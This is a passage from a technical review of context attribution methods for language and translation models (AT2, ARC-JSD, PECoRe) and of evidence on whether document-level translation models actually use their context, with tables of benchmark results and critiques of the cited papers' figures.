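Since the language model never runs without the passages, the values describe the vote, and they describe the model only to the extent that the vote resembles it. A context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the token in the answer. If the context contains "a pair of wings" and the model writes "two wings", "pair" can't receive positive credit for "two".

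That matters less for names, years and numbers, which answers often copy and which Xiao and colleagues targeted. They report accuracy gains of 11–23% on two datasets that test attribution at this level of detail. In the comparison by Trinh and colleagues, however, the model could answer nearly as well without the useful evidence TokenShapley found. Keeping only the method's top-ranked segment preserved 46% of the accuracy gained from context, while removing that segment lost just 6%.

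AT2 predicts the effects of removal from attention weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, observed that attention heads differ greatly in how informative they are. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's field goals, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated text. Averaging all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest. AT2 instead gives each head its own coefficient:

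$$s(c_i) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(c_i)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(c_i)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the tokens of source $c_i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. AT2 learns the coefficients $\theta$ by removing random sets of sources from training examples and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in probability, much as in ContextCite. ContextCite has to repeat its fit for every answer, but AT2 is fitted once per model and can then attribute an answer using only the attention weights from generating it.

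The paper reports that AT2 performs about as well as methods that remove sources for every example, and is several times more efficient. It also applies AT2 to the reasoning that some models write before they answer, to find which steps led to a conclusion. But AT2 requires access to the model's attention weights, which a commercial service may not provide. And since it learns from the effects of removing sources, it can at best reproduce what removal would have shown. Chuang and Cohen-Wang, with other colleagues, have also used removal scores as a training reward for models that write citations.

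### ARC-JSD

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, go back to removing one sentence at a time but change what they measure. Leave-one-out considers only the tokens in the answer, while their method, ARC-JSD, compares the full next-token distributions. A sentence's score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without it, added up over the answer:

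$$\mathrm{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}, C)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}, C \setminus c_i)\big)$$

When Qwen2 1.5B answers "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" contributes most of the score, and the top-ranked sentence is the one that mentions "a pair of wings".

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted an attribution as correct if the top-ranked sentence matched the one that the dataset marks as evidence. This tests whether the method finds the sentence that supports the answer, not whether the model used that sentence. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several reasoning steps, they report that ARC-JSD was more accurate than ContextCite, MIRAGE and ALTI-Logit, by about 10.7% on average. It also had the best balance of accuracy and computation on the other two datasets.

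| Dataset | Questions | Average sentences per context | Runs for ARC-JSD | Runs for ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 440 | 4.8 | about 6 | 32 or 256 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | 51.1 | about 52 | 32 or 256 |
| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 93.6 | about 95 | 32 or 256 |

TyDi QA is an easy test in this form, because a random guess would be right about a fifth of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a version that averaged 166 sentences per context, so results from the two papers aren't comparable.

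Li and colleagues claim that ARC-JSD gives a speedup of up to three times. On MuSiQue, it is roughly that much faster than ContextCite with 256 runs, but ContextCite with 32 runs needs about a third as much compute as ARC-JSD. This is hard to see from their compute formula, which makes ContextCite's compute grow with the square of the number of runs, when each extra run should add the same amount. With 256 runs on MuSiQue, the formula gives ContextCite 7.5 times the compute of ARC-JSD, but the real ratio is about 2.7.

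One reason Li and colleagues give for using Jensen–Shannon divergence is that total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, ignores where it went. But their example also counts against Jensen–Shannon divergence. Three tokens have probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the third token to the second leaves the first in the lead, while moving 0.05 from the first to the second changes the model's choice. Total variation is 0.05 both times. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.018 for the first change and 0.0013 for the second, so it is higher for the change that doesn't affect the output. The better accuracy they report for Jensen–Shannon divergence must have some other explanation.

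Like leave-one-out, ARC-JSD has difficulty with repeated facts, as a comparison of two examples from Li and colleagues shows. In the first, the question asks where a grocery chain's parent company has its headquarters. The sentence linking the chain to Albertsons scores 6.14, and the one placing Albertsons in Boise scores 6.73. In the second, the question asks when a member of the Swedish band Ratata was born. The sentence giving Mauro Scocco's birth date scores 18.64, but the one saying he fronted the band scores only 0.11. Li and colleagues suggest that such rankings could help trace the model's reasoning. A simpler explanation for the low score is that another sentence in the context also connects Scocco to Ratata, so removing either one alone has little effect on the model's output.

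This affects their advice for cases in which every sentence scores very low. If all scores are below 0.02 bits, they would report that the model used no passage, either because it answered from memory or because the passages were irrelevant. In the example with passages A and B, each passage scores about 0.0009 bits if we treat the answer as a single token and everything else as one alternative. Someone following the advice would report that the model had used no evidence, although the context had raised the answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.92.

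The printed scores don't fit the formula either. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 1 bit per token, yet one sentence scores 41.86 for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." The ranking of sentences may still be correct, but it is unclear how a threshold of 0.02 bits relates to these scores.

### Heads and layers that respond to the context

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which parts of a model use the retrieved sentence. Using a technique called the logit lens, they converted the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer directly into token probabilities, as if it were the output of the whole model. They did this with and without the top-ranked sentence in the context, and ranked the components by the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

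The most responsive attention heads were mostly in the higher layers, though Gemma 2 2B also had some relevant heads in its lower layers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The most responsive feed-forward layers were the middle and higher ones.

To check this, they ranked the layers a second way, by how far each one moved the model's internal prediction towards the token it generated. They correlated each ranking with the average of the two. The reported correlations range from 6.65 to 8.06, but a correlation can't exceed 1. If the decimal point is misplaced, the range is 0.67 to 0.81. Even that would be weak evidence, because each ranking is part of the average it is compared with. Two unrelated rankings would each have a correlation of about 0.7 with their average, although this comparison is rough because the paper uses top-ten lists.

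Switching components off is a better test. Disabling the ten highest-ranked heads changed the models' output distributions by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random results varied widely, with a spread of 0.76, so some random sets probably had as large an effect. In Qwen2 1.5B on TyDi QA, disabling a single component reduced attribution accuracy more when that component had a high score.

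They also tried to reduce errors by weakening the top five heads and feed-forward layers, to as little as 70% of their normal strength, when these were pushing the model away from its answer. On HotpotQA, the share of Qwen2 7B's answers that contradicted the correct answer even though the attributed sentence contained it fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening random components lowered it only to 12.7% and made the answers less accurate overall. The sample was 200 questions, so the improvement is about ten answers.

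## How well attributions match the cues human annotators mark

Plausibility tests compare an attribution with words that people have marked, while removal tests compare it with the model's own behaviour. For document-level translation, most of the marked words come from SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations), a set of English–French subtitles. Yin, Fernandes and colleagues hired 20 freelance translators to create it for *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021).

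### How translators choose a pronoun

Each translator saw an English subtitle containing "it" or "they" and two French versions that differed only in the gender of the pronoun. The translators chose the correct version, rated their confidence and highlighted the words that had helped them. If any one of several words would have been enough, they marked only the most salient. The dataset has 19,372 annotations of 14,000 subtitles.

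Yin and colleagues also varied how much context the translators saw. With no earlier sentences, they chose correctly 78% of the time. This rose to 91% with the previous English sentence, 93% with the previous French sentence, and 96% with five earlier sentences in both languages. Seeing the antecedent made even more difference, as the translators were right 96% of the time when the text they saw included it and 75% when it didn't.

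Given five earlier sentences in each language, the annotators highlighted cues in the earlier French for 6,011 subtitles and in the earlier English for only 711. This makes sense because French nouns have grammatical gender and English nouns don't.

The translators agreed on the correct pronoun 91% of the time, but less often on which words had helped. Yin and colleagues measured agreement on those words with F1, which combines precision (the share of one translator's highlighted words that the other also highlighted) and recall (the same share in the other direction). The average between two translators was 0.52, about what they would score if each highlighted two words and they had one in common. Yin and colleagues call this high agreement, but an attribution method that reproduced one translator's highlights perfectly would still score only about 0.52 against another's.

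### Whether attention falls on the marked words

Yin and colleagues then trained a translation model with five sentences of context in each language and checked where it attended when handling the ambiguous pronoun. They used 1,000 SCAT examples and reported the best-scoring attention head of each type. In the best encoder head, which processes the English, 61% of attention fell on the marked words, compared with 4% if attention were spread evenly. In the best decoder heads, the share was 13% for attention to the English and 10% for attention to the French. The model's attention therefore matched the translators' markings least in the French text, where the translators had found most of their cues.

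The 61% is also a best case, since the encoder had 48 heads and this was the one that agreed most.

Next, they tried to train the model's attention to match the translators'. On SCAT examples, the training objective included a penalty that grew with the KL divergence between the model's attention and an even distribution over the marked words. They trained one model with this penalty from the start and another with it only after the model had learned to translate.

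| Measure | No attention training | From the start | After learning to translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, with human translations as French context | 33.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| F1 on ambiguous pronouns in generated translations | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| DiscEvalMT pronoun items, ranking | 60.0% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| DiscEvalMT word-choice items, ranking | 55.0% | 56.0% | 52.5% |

Both trained models translated pronouns better, but neither improved significantly at word choice, which depends on different cues. More human-like attention didn't reliably improve results either. Decoder attention agreed more closely with the translators in the model that received the penalty later, but that model did worse than the other on DiscEvalMT's pronouns.

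To test whether the models relied on the marked words, Yin and colleagues masked parts of the context and measured how often each model still preferred the correct pronoun.

| Masked words | No attention training | From the start | After learning to translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Words the translators marked | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Random tenth of the context | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
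| All context | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

For the ordinary model, masking the translators' cues did about as much damage as masking random words. Yin and colleagues conclude that such models don't use the relevant context, which is a little too strong. The random masking covered a tenth of the words in ten sentences, probably more than a translator would highlight, so each marked word still mattered more than average. But the result does show that one can infer little from the encoder head that gave 61% of its attention to those words.

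The model that received the penalty later relied heavily on the cues annotators had marked. Without those cues, its accuracy fell to 55%, barely better than guessing between two candidates. It had reached 68.7% with no context, so the remaining context apparently led it to wrong answers.

### The PECoRe test sets

To test PECoRe, Sarti and colleagues needed labels for both context-sensitive tokens and their cues. SCAT was the only dataset they knew of that had both, but the script that extracted its pronouns had sometimes found "it" inside another word, such as "hit" in "the soccer ball hit your chest". Many cues were also in the same sentence as the pronoun, so those examples couldn't be used to test whether a model relies on earlier sentences. Sarti and colleagues kept only the examples with cues in earlier sentences and checked them by hand, which left 250 of the 1,000 test examples, a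 subset they call SCAT+.

The evaluation also includes the 400 DiscEvalMT items. Comparing the paired French translations was enough to identify the context-sensitive word, and two annotators marked the cues. For "Hand me that bow", the cue is "shoot" in one context and "wrapping" in the other. The annotators' labels overlapped by 97% for pronouns and 90% for word choice, far more than in SCAT, because the sentences are simple.

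The models were two sizes of OpusMT, which translates between one pair of languages, and mBART-50, which can translate into 50 languages. Sarti and colleagues trained each on 242,000 examples from TED talks with up to four sentences of context, then on about 11,000 translations from SCAT. The table shows how often each model's translation contained the expected word, and how often it did so only when the model had context.

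| Model | Test set | Correct before training | Correct after training | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpusMT Small | SCAT+ | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| OpusMT Small | DiscEvalMT pronouns | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| OpusMT Small | DiscEvalMT word choice | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| OpusMT Large | SCAT+ | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| OpusMT Large | DiscEvalMT pronouns | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| OpusMT Large | DiscEvalMT word choice | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
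| mBART-50 | SCAT+ | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| mBART-50 | DiscEvalMT pronouns | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| mBART-50 | DiscEvalMT word choice | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

These are the figures in the main text. An appendix gives slightly different ones for mBART-50 on DiscEvalMT pronouns, 0.64 and 0.29.

The models improved most on SCAT+, which resembles the subtitles they had trained on. The last column matters most for testing attribution, because it counts the translations in which context clearly changed the result. For OpusMT Large, the count is about 145 translations in SCAT+, 62 for DiscEvalMT pronouns and only 20 for word choice. Any conclusion about how well a method finds context-dependent word choices is therefore based on very few sentences.

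### Scoring the two steps

The main score in these experiments is macro F1, which is usually the average of the F1 for marked tokens and the F1 for unmarked tokens. Suppose a context has 100 tokens and annotators marked two. A method that selects nothing gets 0 for the marked tokens and 0.99 for the unmarked ones, for a macro F1 of about 0.50, so a score of 0.5 may be no better than finding no cues at all. A method that selects two tokens and gets one right scores about 0.74. On this scale, the ordinary F1 of 0.52 between two SCAT translators would be roughly 0.75.

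Macro F1 also depends on the rule that decides which scores are high enough to mark a cue. Sarti and colleagues therefore computed the area under the precision–recall curve as well, which covers every possible threshold. They treat macro F1 as a lower bound on plausibility and this area as an upper bound, because nobody knows the best threshold in advance. They present both measures as box plots without a table of values, so the ranking of methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

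### Which tokens the first step found

KL divergence matched the labels at least as well as P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio. All three did well for every dataset and model on translations that were correct only with context. Relative context saliency did poorly.

P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio did worse on the full test sets, especially for word choice. Sarti and colleagues link this to how rarely the models had seen such cases in training. The labels probably contribute too, because they mark words that should depend on context, whether or not the model used context to produce them. OpusMT Large produced the expected word in about 76 of the 200 word-choice items, and in 56 of those it did so even without context. If context had no effect on a labelled word, a low score is correct for the model but reduces the metric's agreement with the labels.

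The good results on context-dependent translations are limited evidence for the metrics, for a related reason. Sarti and colleagues selected these translations because the expected word appeared with context and disappeared without it. In most of them, context must therefore have raised the word's probability, and P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio measure that increase. The results confirm that the metrics can pick out the right word in the sentence when context has a large effect, but they don't show how the metrics handle subtler effects.

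### Which cues the second step found

To test the second step alone, Sarti and colleagues gave each attribution method the labelled context-sensitive token and compared the cues it found with those the annotators had marked. They then repeated the test end to end, using the tokens that KL divergence had flagged in the first step.

The two versions of the gradient norm, one based on probability difference and the other on KL divergence, were the most robust across datasets, but their scores varied widely between examples.

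All the methods found cues more easily in models that received only English context than in models that also received French. Sarti and colleagues take this as further evidence that models have trouble with long contexts. The difference may also come from the scoring. With both languages, a cue such as "shoot" also appears in French as *tirer*, and a model that relied on only one of the two could score lower for not using the other. Although their cues were harder to find, the models with French context were more accurate when they needed context. For OpusMT Large on SCAT+, 58% of translations were correct only with context, compared with 41% for the version with only English context.

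Scores fell in the end-to-end test, as expected, because mistakes in the first step carry over to the second. The drop was larger for SCAT+ and DiscEvalMT pronouns than for word choice. Tests that start from labelled tokens may therefore overestimate how well attributions match the cues annotators mark on the kinds of text a model was trained on.

The best attention head's agreement with annotators fell the most in the end-to-end test. For pronouns, the head that agrees best with annotators would probably attend from the pronoun to its antecedent. In the end-to-end test, the first step may also flag the formal "your" in *votre poitrine*, which depends on an earlier *vous*. A head that finds antecedents would not necessarily attend to that *vous*. Sarti and colleagues likewise suggest that such heads fail to generalise to other uses of context. Using the annotators' labels to choose the head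 also gave it an advantage that no real user would have, and the end-to-end test removes part of that advantage.

### Examples from Wikipedia

Sarti and colleagues also ran the whole pipeline on Flores-101, a translation benchmark of short runs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences with no marked cues. They used KL divergence in both steps.

In one example, the model mistakenly used *elles* instead of *ils* for the king and Madam Elizabeth, and PECoRe traced the error to "mob of market women". The explanation is convincing because the phrase refers to women, but a gradient norm doesn't show whether the phrase made *elles* more or less likely, and "Madam Elizabeth" is feminine too. A more direct test would be to replace "market women" with "market men" and check whether the model then used *ils*.

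The score that became "26:00" after a kick-off time is more unusual, because mBART-50 also mistranslated it without context. It translated "a comfortable 26-00 win" as a win "of 26", leaving out half of the score. The context replaced one mistake with another, so counting only correct translations would have shown no change.

Some mistakes spread from the model's own earlier output. mBART-50 correctly translated "reindeer" as *rennes* when given a sentence alone. Given the full passage, it mistranslated the word as *renards* (foxes) in the previous sentence and then repeated the error. PECoRe traced the second *renards* to the first, so a human editor can see where to make the correction. Context could also improve a translation. OpusMT Large translated "WiFi door bell" as a WiFi door (*porte*) without context and as a doorbell (*sonnette*) with it.

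Sarti and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate what the method can find, so the examples don't show how often it finds a real cause or how often these models misuse context.

### Problems with human agreement as a test

Because SCAT's labels cover only gendered pronouns, the evaluation counted other context-dependent words, such as *votre* in *votre poitrine*, as mistakes. Sarti and colleagues found several such cases among the apparent mistakes and conclude that their scores for the first step are a lower bound. That is plausible, but they don't report how many of the apparent mistakes were correct. Agreement can also be accidental. Translators most often highlighted nouns and names, so a method that tends to score nouns highly would match some of their labels regardless of which words the model used.

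SCAT's instructions cause a similar problem for cues, because translators marked only the most salient words. A model may use an antecedent, its article and an earlier pronoun together, and a method that correctly identified all three would get a lower precision score.

Yin and colleagues also caution that choosing between two finished translations differs from translating. A translator might pay more attention to the English to understand it, while someone who only has to choose between *il* and *elle* can scan the French for a gendered noun. They suggest tracking translators' eye movements as they work, which would show where people look but not what a model used.

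The market women example still shows the most serious problem. PECoRe's attribution would score zero against the human annotations, while one that highlighted the royal couple would get a perfect score and hide the cause of the error. Plausibility scores are least trustworthy in cases like this, where attribution is most useful.

Restricting the test to correct translations that needed context only reduces the problem, because a model can still get the right pronoun by copying an earlier one instead of finding the noun. It is better to combine the human labels with an intervention, as Yin and colleagues did with masking. If an attribution matches the words the translators marked, and masking those words changes the pronoun, that is evidence that the cue makes sense and that the model used it.

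Agreement with annotators also doesn't show that an attribution would help someone correct a translation. In *From Insights to Impact*, a summary of his dissertation, Sarti (2026) argues that research on the inner workings of translation models has rarely benefited users in practice.

### Later data and language models

Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the cost of human annotation. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* compared SCAT's human-marked cues with antecedents identified by software. It used ALTI+ to measure what share of the input's total contribution to a pronoun came from the cues. ALTI+ is an attribution method that traces contributions through the layers, much as attention rollout does.

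| English–French model | Human-marked cues | Software-identified antecedents | All context, on the human-marked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single sentences, then given context | 1.25% | 3.57% | 87.12% |
| Trained with context in the same encoder | 1.03% | 2.59% | 74.23% |
| Trained with context in separate encoders | 0.53% | 0.25% | 2.49% |

Both kinds of label rank the models in the same order, so the paper concludes that software can replace annotators where no annotations exist. But the percentages differ by a factor of two or three, and the order depends on the denominator. As a share of the contribution from context alone, the human-marked cues account for 1.4% in each of the first two models and 21% in the third. The third model used little context, but concentrated more of that use on the cues.

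The first model also shows that attribution to the cues can be high even when translation quality is low. It had the highest percentage for the human-marked cues, but with context it scored 9.4 BLEU on French TED talks, compared with 35.6 for the second model. The paper therefore treats attribution to the cues and pronoun accuracy as separate measures.

There is less evidence for large language models. Sarti and colleagues applied PECoRe to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, but only as an illustration, and they didn't score the results against human labels. In one example, a customer asked to return something bought two months earlier. The model refused because the purchase was outside the 30-day limit, and PECoRe traced "30" to the refund policy in the prompt. In another, PECoRe traced a building's construction date to the passage, although the model had miscalculated the building's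 age.

*Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) examined five language models as translators, using ALTI-Logit and a method that erases parts of the input. Antecedents received the smallest share of the attribution in the two best translators, EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B. The paper takes this as a reason to train models to focus on relevant context, but it found no clear pattern across the five models. If antecedents receive the smallest share in the best translators, a low share is weak evidence that a model handles pronouns badly. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) also measured attribution in language models, but for whole parts of the prompt, which doesn't test whether the models use the specific words a translator would mark.

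A more direct test is to change the model's attention and see whether it translates better. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) forced individual attention heads to give 99% of their attention to a cue, then measured how often the model preferred the correct translation. Testing every head on every kind of cue would have taken too much compute, so they used gradients to choose the most promising heads. They studied 50 phenomena, including gender, formality and missing verbs, in four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

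A head's average attention to a cue didn't necessarily relate to the model's performance. Maka and colleagues suggest that models develop redundant heads, so a head can attend to the right word without the translation depending on it. They also found general-purpose heads that improved performance when forced to attend to several kinds of cue. PECoRe's best attention head failed to generalise, but the two findings need not conflict. Sarti and colleagues picked that head for its agreement with annotators, while Maka and colleagues looked for heads that could improve the translation.

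Neither their contrastive tests nor the word alignments that Appicharla and colleagues used add new human-marked cues. SCAT and DiscEvalMT cover only English–French pronouns and word choice, so there is still little human evidence for judging attributions for politeness, ellipsis or verb forms.

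## Whether translation models use document context

Attribution methods identify the context words that influenced a translation, so they presuppose that the model used its context. Early document-level systems often scored higher on BLEU than systems that translated one sentence at a time, and researchers usually credited the extra sentences for the gain. Two groups showed in 2019 and 2020 that much of it had another cause.

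### Gains that didn't depend on the context

Kim, Tran and Ney (2019), in *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?*, trained models to translate TED talks into Italian and news commentary into German, with the previous English sentence as context. Their best models were multi-encoder models, which have a separate encoder for the context. Context raised BLEU by 1.1 points for Italian and 1.4 for German. The gain stayed about the same when they discarded the order of the context words. Context still helped when they kept only names, dates and other named entities, which made up 13% of the words.

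Speakers of Italian and German examined the 1,625 test sentences that the context-aware models had translated better. In 23 of them, the improvement involved coreference, such as matching a pronoun to its antecedent. In another 99, the model had chosen a word that fitted the topic. In the other 92.5%, the improvement had no visible connection to the previous sentence. Context could explain 23% of the improvements in Italian but only 3% in German.

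Even some of the explained cases are doubtful. For "the President said", one German model wrote *so der Präsident* without context and *sagte der Präsident* with it. Kim and colleagues count this as coreference because the model attended to "Trump" in the previous sentence. But both are normal ways to attribute a quotation in German, and neither requires the earlier sentence. The unexplained cases may also be weak evidence of context use, because any two separately trained models will each translate some sentences better than the other.

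Kim and colleagues suspected that the context had mainly acted as a regulariser, something that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely during training. The training sets had only 227,000 and 329,000 sentences, so the models were prone to overfitting. The researchers tested the idea with dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The table shows BLEU scores.

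| Training | Italian, no context | Italian, with context | German, no context | German, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout of 0.1 | 31.4 | 32.5 | 28.9 | 30.3 |
| Dropout of 0.3 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Much more training data | not tested | not tested | 40.2 | 39.9 |

More dropout improved the models by more than context had, and context then no longer helped.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, put the idea to a harsher test. They trained multi-encoder models with the real previous sentence as context, with words drawn at random from the vocabulary, or with the same fixed sentence every time. In one of their designs, the model mixes the context into its representation $H$ of the current sentence:

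$$\tilde{H} = g\,\bar{H} + (1 - g)\,H$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is what attention extracts from the context, and $g$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. Even a useless $\bar{H}$ shifts the representation a little, so the decoder has to learn not to rely on its exact values. To imitate this effect, they also trained a model with no context encoder and added random Gaussian noise to $H$. These are the BLEU scores with dropout of 0.3:

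| Context in training | Chinese–English | French–English | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 36.9 | 30.2 | 31.1 |
| Previous sentence | 19.8 | 37.4 | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| Random words | 20.1 | 37.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| One fixed sentence | 20.0 | 37.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| None, with added noise | 19.9 | 37.4 | 30.9 | 31.3 |

Models given real context did no better than models given random words. When Li and colleagues switched off the context encoder of the English–German model after training it on real context, BLEU rose from 30.7 to 31.1. They conclude that the context encoder works mainly as a noise generator. But a fixed sentence is hardly noise, so part of the gain may come from the extra parameters or the second round of training that these models received. The benefit of random context and added noise shrank as the training data grew from 500,000 to 5 million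 sentence pairs, as expected of a regulariser.

Zheng, Yue and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Making the Most of Context in Neural Machine Translation*, disputed that context had so little to offer, arguing that earlier models had made poor use of the whole document. They reported gains of up to 2.1 BLEU with a new design, and benefits from sentences far beyond the nearest two or three. But a BLEU gain alone doesn't show that a model uses the context, because BLEU would also rise if the context only acted as a regulariser.

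### Attention that follows pronouns

In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) had already tried to rule out the regulariser explanation. They trained a model on 2 million pairs of English and Russian subtitles, with the previous English sentence as context. It scored 30.14 BLEU when tested with the correct contexts and 29.69 when they were shuffled, while a model without context scored 29.46. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on having the right sentence. A model given the next sentence instead scored only 29.31, which suggests that the gain didn't come from general information about the topic.

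Li and colleagues used the same subtitle data and found no gain from context once they increased dropout. But they measured only BLEU over the whole test set, while Voita and colleagues also scored sentences in which "it" refers to a noun in the previous sentence. On those sentences, the gain from context depended heavily on the Russian pronoun.

| Russian translation of "it" | BLEU without context | BLEU with context | Gain |
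|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 26.9 | 27.2 | 0.3 |
| Neuter | 22.1 | 24.0 | 1.9 |
| Plural | 18.2 | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| Feminine | 21.8 | 26.6 | 4.8 |

The model without context tended to use the masculine, so context had little to correct where the masculine was right. A regulariser should help all four groups about equally, since noise contains no information about gender. Both papers can therefore be right. Most of the average gain may come from regularisation, while a few sentences improve because the model used the context.

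Voita and colleagues also measured the weights of the attention layer, the only route by which information from the context could reach the translation. The model usually attended to the markers at the start and end of the context sentence, perhaps as a way of ignoring its content. It attended most to actual context words when translating "it", "yours" and, less predictably, "yes".

Human annotators marked the antecedent of "it" in 500 examples to test whether the model's attention found antecedents. Most of the examples had an antecedent in the context sentence. The word the model attended to most was within the marked antecedent 72% of the time, compared with 54% accuracy for always choosing the last noun and 77% for a dedicated coreference program.

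This is good evidence that the model had learned something about anaphora, but not that context helps more when the model attends to it more. For example, the model attended to context most in short sentences, yet context improved their translations no more than those of longer sentences.

### How much context, and in which language

Fernandes and colleagues used CXMI, the amount by which context makes reference translations more probable, to compare different amounts of context. They trained some models with up to four previous source sentences and others with up to four previous target sentences. They also compared models trained only on about 200,000 sentences of TED talks with models first trained on 82 million German or 104 million French sentence pairs from the web.

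The first context sentence increased CXMI by far the most. Further sentences added less and less, and extra source sentences could reduce CXMI for models trained only on TED talks. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found only marginal gains from more than one context sentence, even after filtering the context down to its useful words.

Target context had a larger effect than source context. The models with web training used target context more than the others did, but barely used source context. One reason is that only the target-language nouns show gender. The test may also favour target context, because the previous reference sentences reveal the human translator's habits. In one talk, the translator rendered "It was more entertaining" as the fragment *und unterhaltsamer* ("and more entertaining"), which makes sense only as a continuation of the previous German sentence.

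Fernandes and colleagues then tried to make models use context more. Their method, context-aware word dropout, replaces random words of the current source sentence with a placeholder during training but leaves the context intact. If "door" is missing from the current sentence, the model has to use the previous ones to infer it. CXMI rose steadily as they masked more words, even though the test sentences were complete. The table gives results for English–German. The context-aware models received one previous sentence in each language.

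| Pretrained on web data | Context | Words masked in training | BLEU | ContraPro pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0% | 26.4 | 43.0% |
| No | None | 10% | 27.3 | not reported |
| No | Both languages | 0% | 26.9 | 61.1% |
| No | Both languages | 10% | 27.7 | 66.0% |
| Yes | None | 0% | 35.1 | 46.6% |
| Yes | Both languages | 0% | 34.5 | 80.3% |
| Yes | Both languages | 10% | 34.5 | 80.4% |

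Masking raised BLEU by 0.9 points whether or not the model had context, so this gain probably comes from regularisation. The five-point gain on pronouns is harder to explain that way, because most of the items need context. Masking made almost no difference in the pretrained models. Pretraining itself improved context use far more than masking did, raising pronoun accuracy from 61% to 80%.

Masking 20% of the words also raised a multi-encoder model's pronoun accuracy from 42.9% to 47.6%. Without masking, the model had been no more accurate on pronouns than a model without context. Evidently, a model with an encoder for context doesn't necessarily learn to use that context.

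### Comparing correct, random and missing context

In a perturbation test, a model translates the same sentences three times, with the correct context, with random context and with no context. Comparing correct context with no context shows whether context helps. Comparing correct context with random context shows whether its content matters, and comparing random context with no context shows whether unrelated text disrupts the model. The test should measure both overall translation quality and accuracy on context-dependent words, because the two results can differ.

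*On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* applied most of this design to a concatenation model, which receives context and current sentence as one long input, and to a multi-encoder model. The correct context was five previous source sentences and the model's own translations of them. The random context was an equally long string of tokens from the vocabulary. These are the results for English–German:

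| Model | Measure | Correct context | Random context | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | BLEU | 23.3 | 20.2 | 23.4 |
| Concatenation | COMET | 75.4 | 68.2 | 75.4 |
| Concatenation | ContraPro pronouns | 58% | not tested | 45% |
| Multi-encoder | BLEU | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Multi-encoder | COMET | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| Multi-encoder | ContraPro pronouns | 43% | not tested | 43% |

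A high BLEU score with the correct context doesn't show that a model uses that context. The multi-encoder model has the best BLEU score with the correct context, but its scores barely change with random context, and context doesn't help it translate pronouns. Context raises the concatenation model's pronoun accuracy by 13 percentage points but doesn't raise its BLEU score.

An average score misses this because so few words are affected. The TED test set contains 2,271 sentences and about 41,000 tokens, of which the MuDA tagger identifies 180 as pronouns that may depend on context. If context corrected another 13% of them, about 23 words would change, or one word in every hundred sentences. In the web-trained models of Fernandes and colleagues, adding context even lowered the BLEU score by 0.6 points while pronoun accuracy rose from 47% to 80%.

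Even a measure designed for pronouns may not show the effect of context on some test sets. When the models had to generate translations, the concatenation model's pronoun F1 on the TED talks was 60, slightly below the 62 of a model that translated single sentences. On ContraPro, which contains many more ambiguous pronouns, the concatenation model scored 48 and the single-sentence model scored 39.

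The concatenation model's loss of three BLEU points with random context doesn't establish that it uses document context, because random tokens resemble nothing in its training data and may simply have disrupted the translation. Replacing the context with real sentences from another document, much as Voita and colleagues did by shuffling, is a fairer control. Comparing pronoun accuracy with the right and the wrong document would be most informative, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

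Appicharla, Gain and Pal (2023), in *A Case Study on Context Encoding*, trained multi-encoder models with the previous two sentences, two random sentences, or a mixture of both as context. They found that a model could do well on ContraPro, a pronoun test, even with random context. A random sentence doesn't contain the antecedent, so the model must have got those answers right some other way, such as by using the pronoun's own sentence or defaulting to a pronoun that happened to be correct. Appicharla et al. nevertheless argue from the models' internal representations that the context encoder provides useful information about the discourse and not just noise. Mixing real and random context generally worked best, which would make sense if context both regularises a model and gives it useful information.

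### Changing what an attention head attends to

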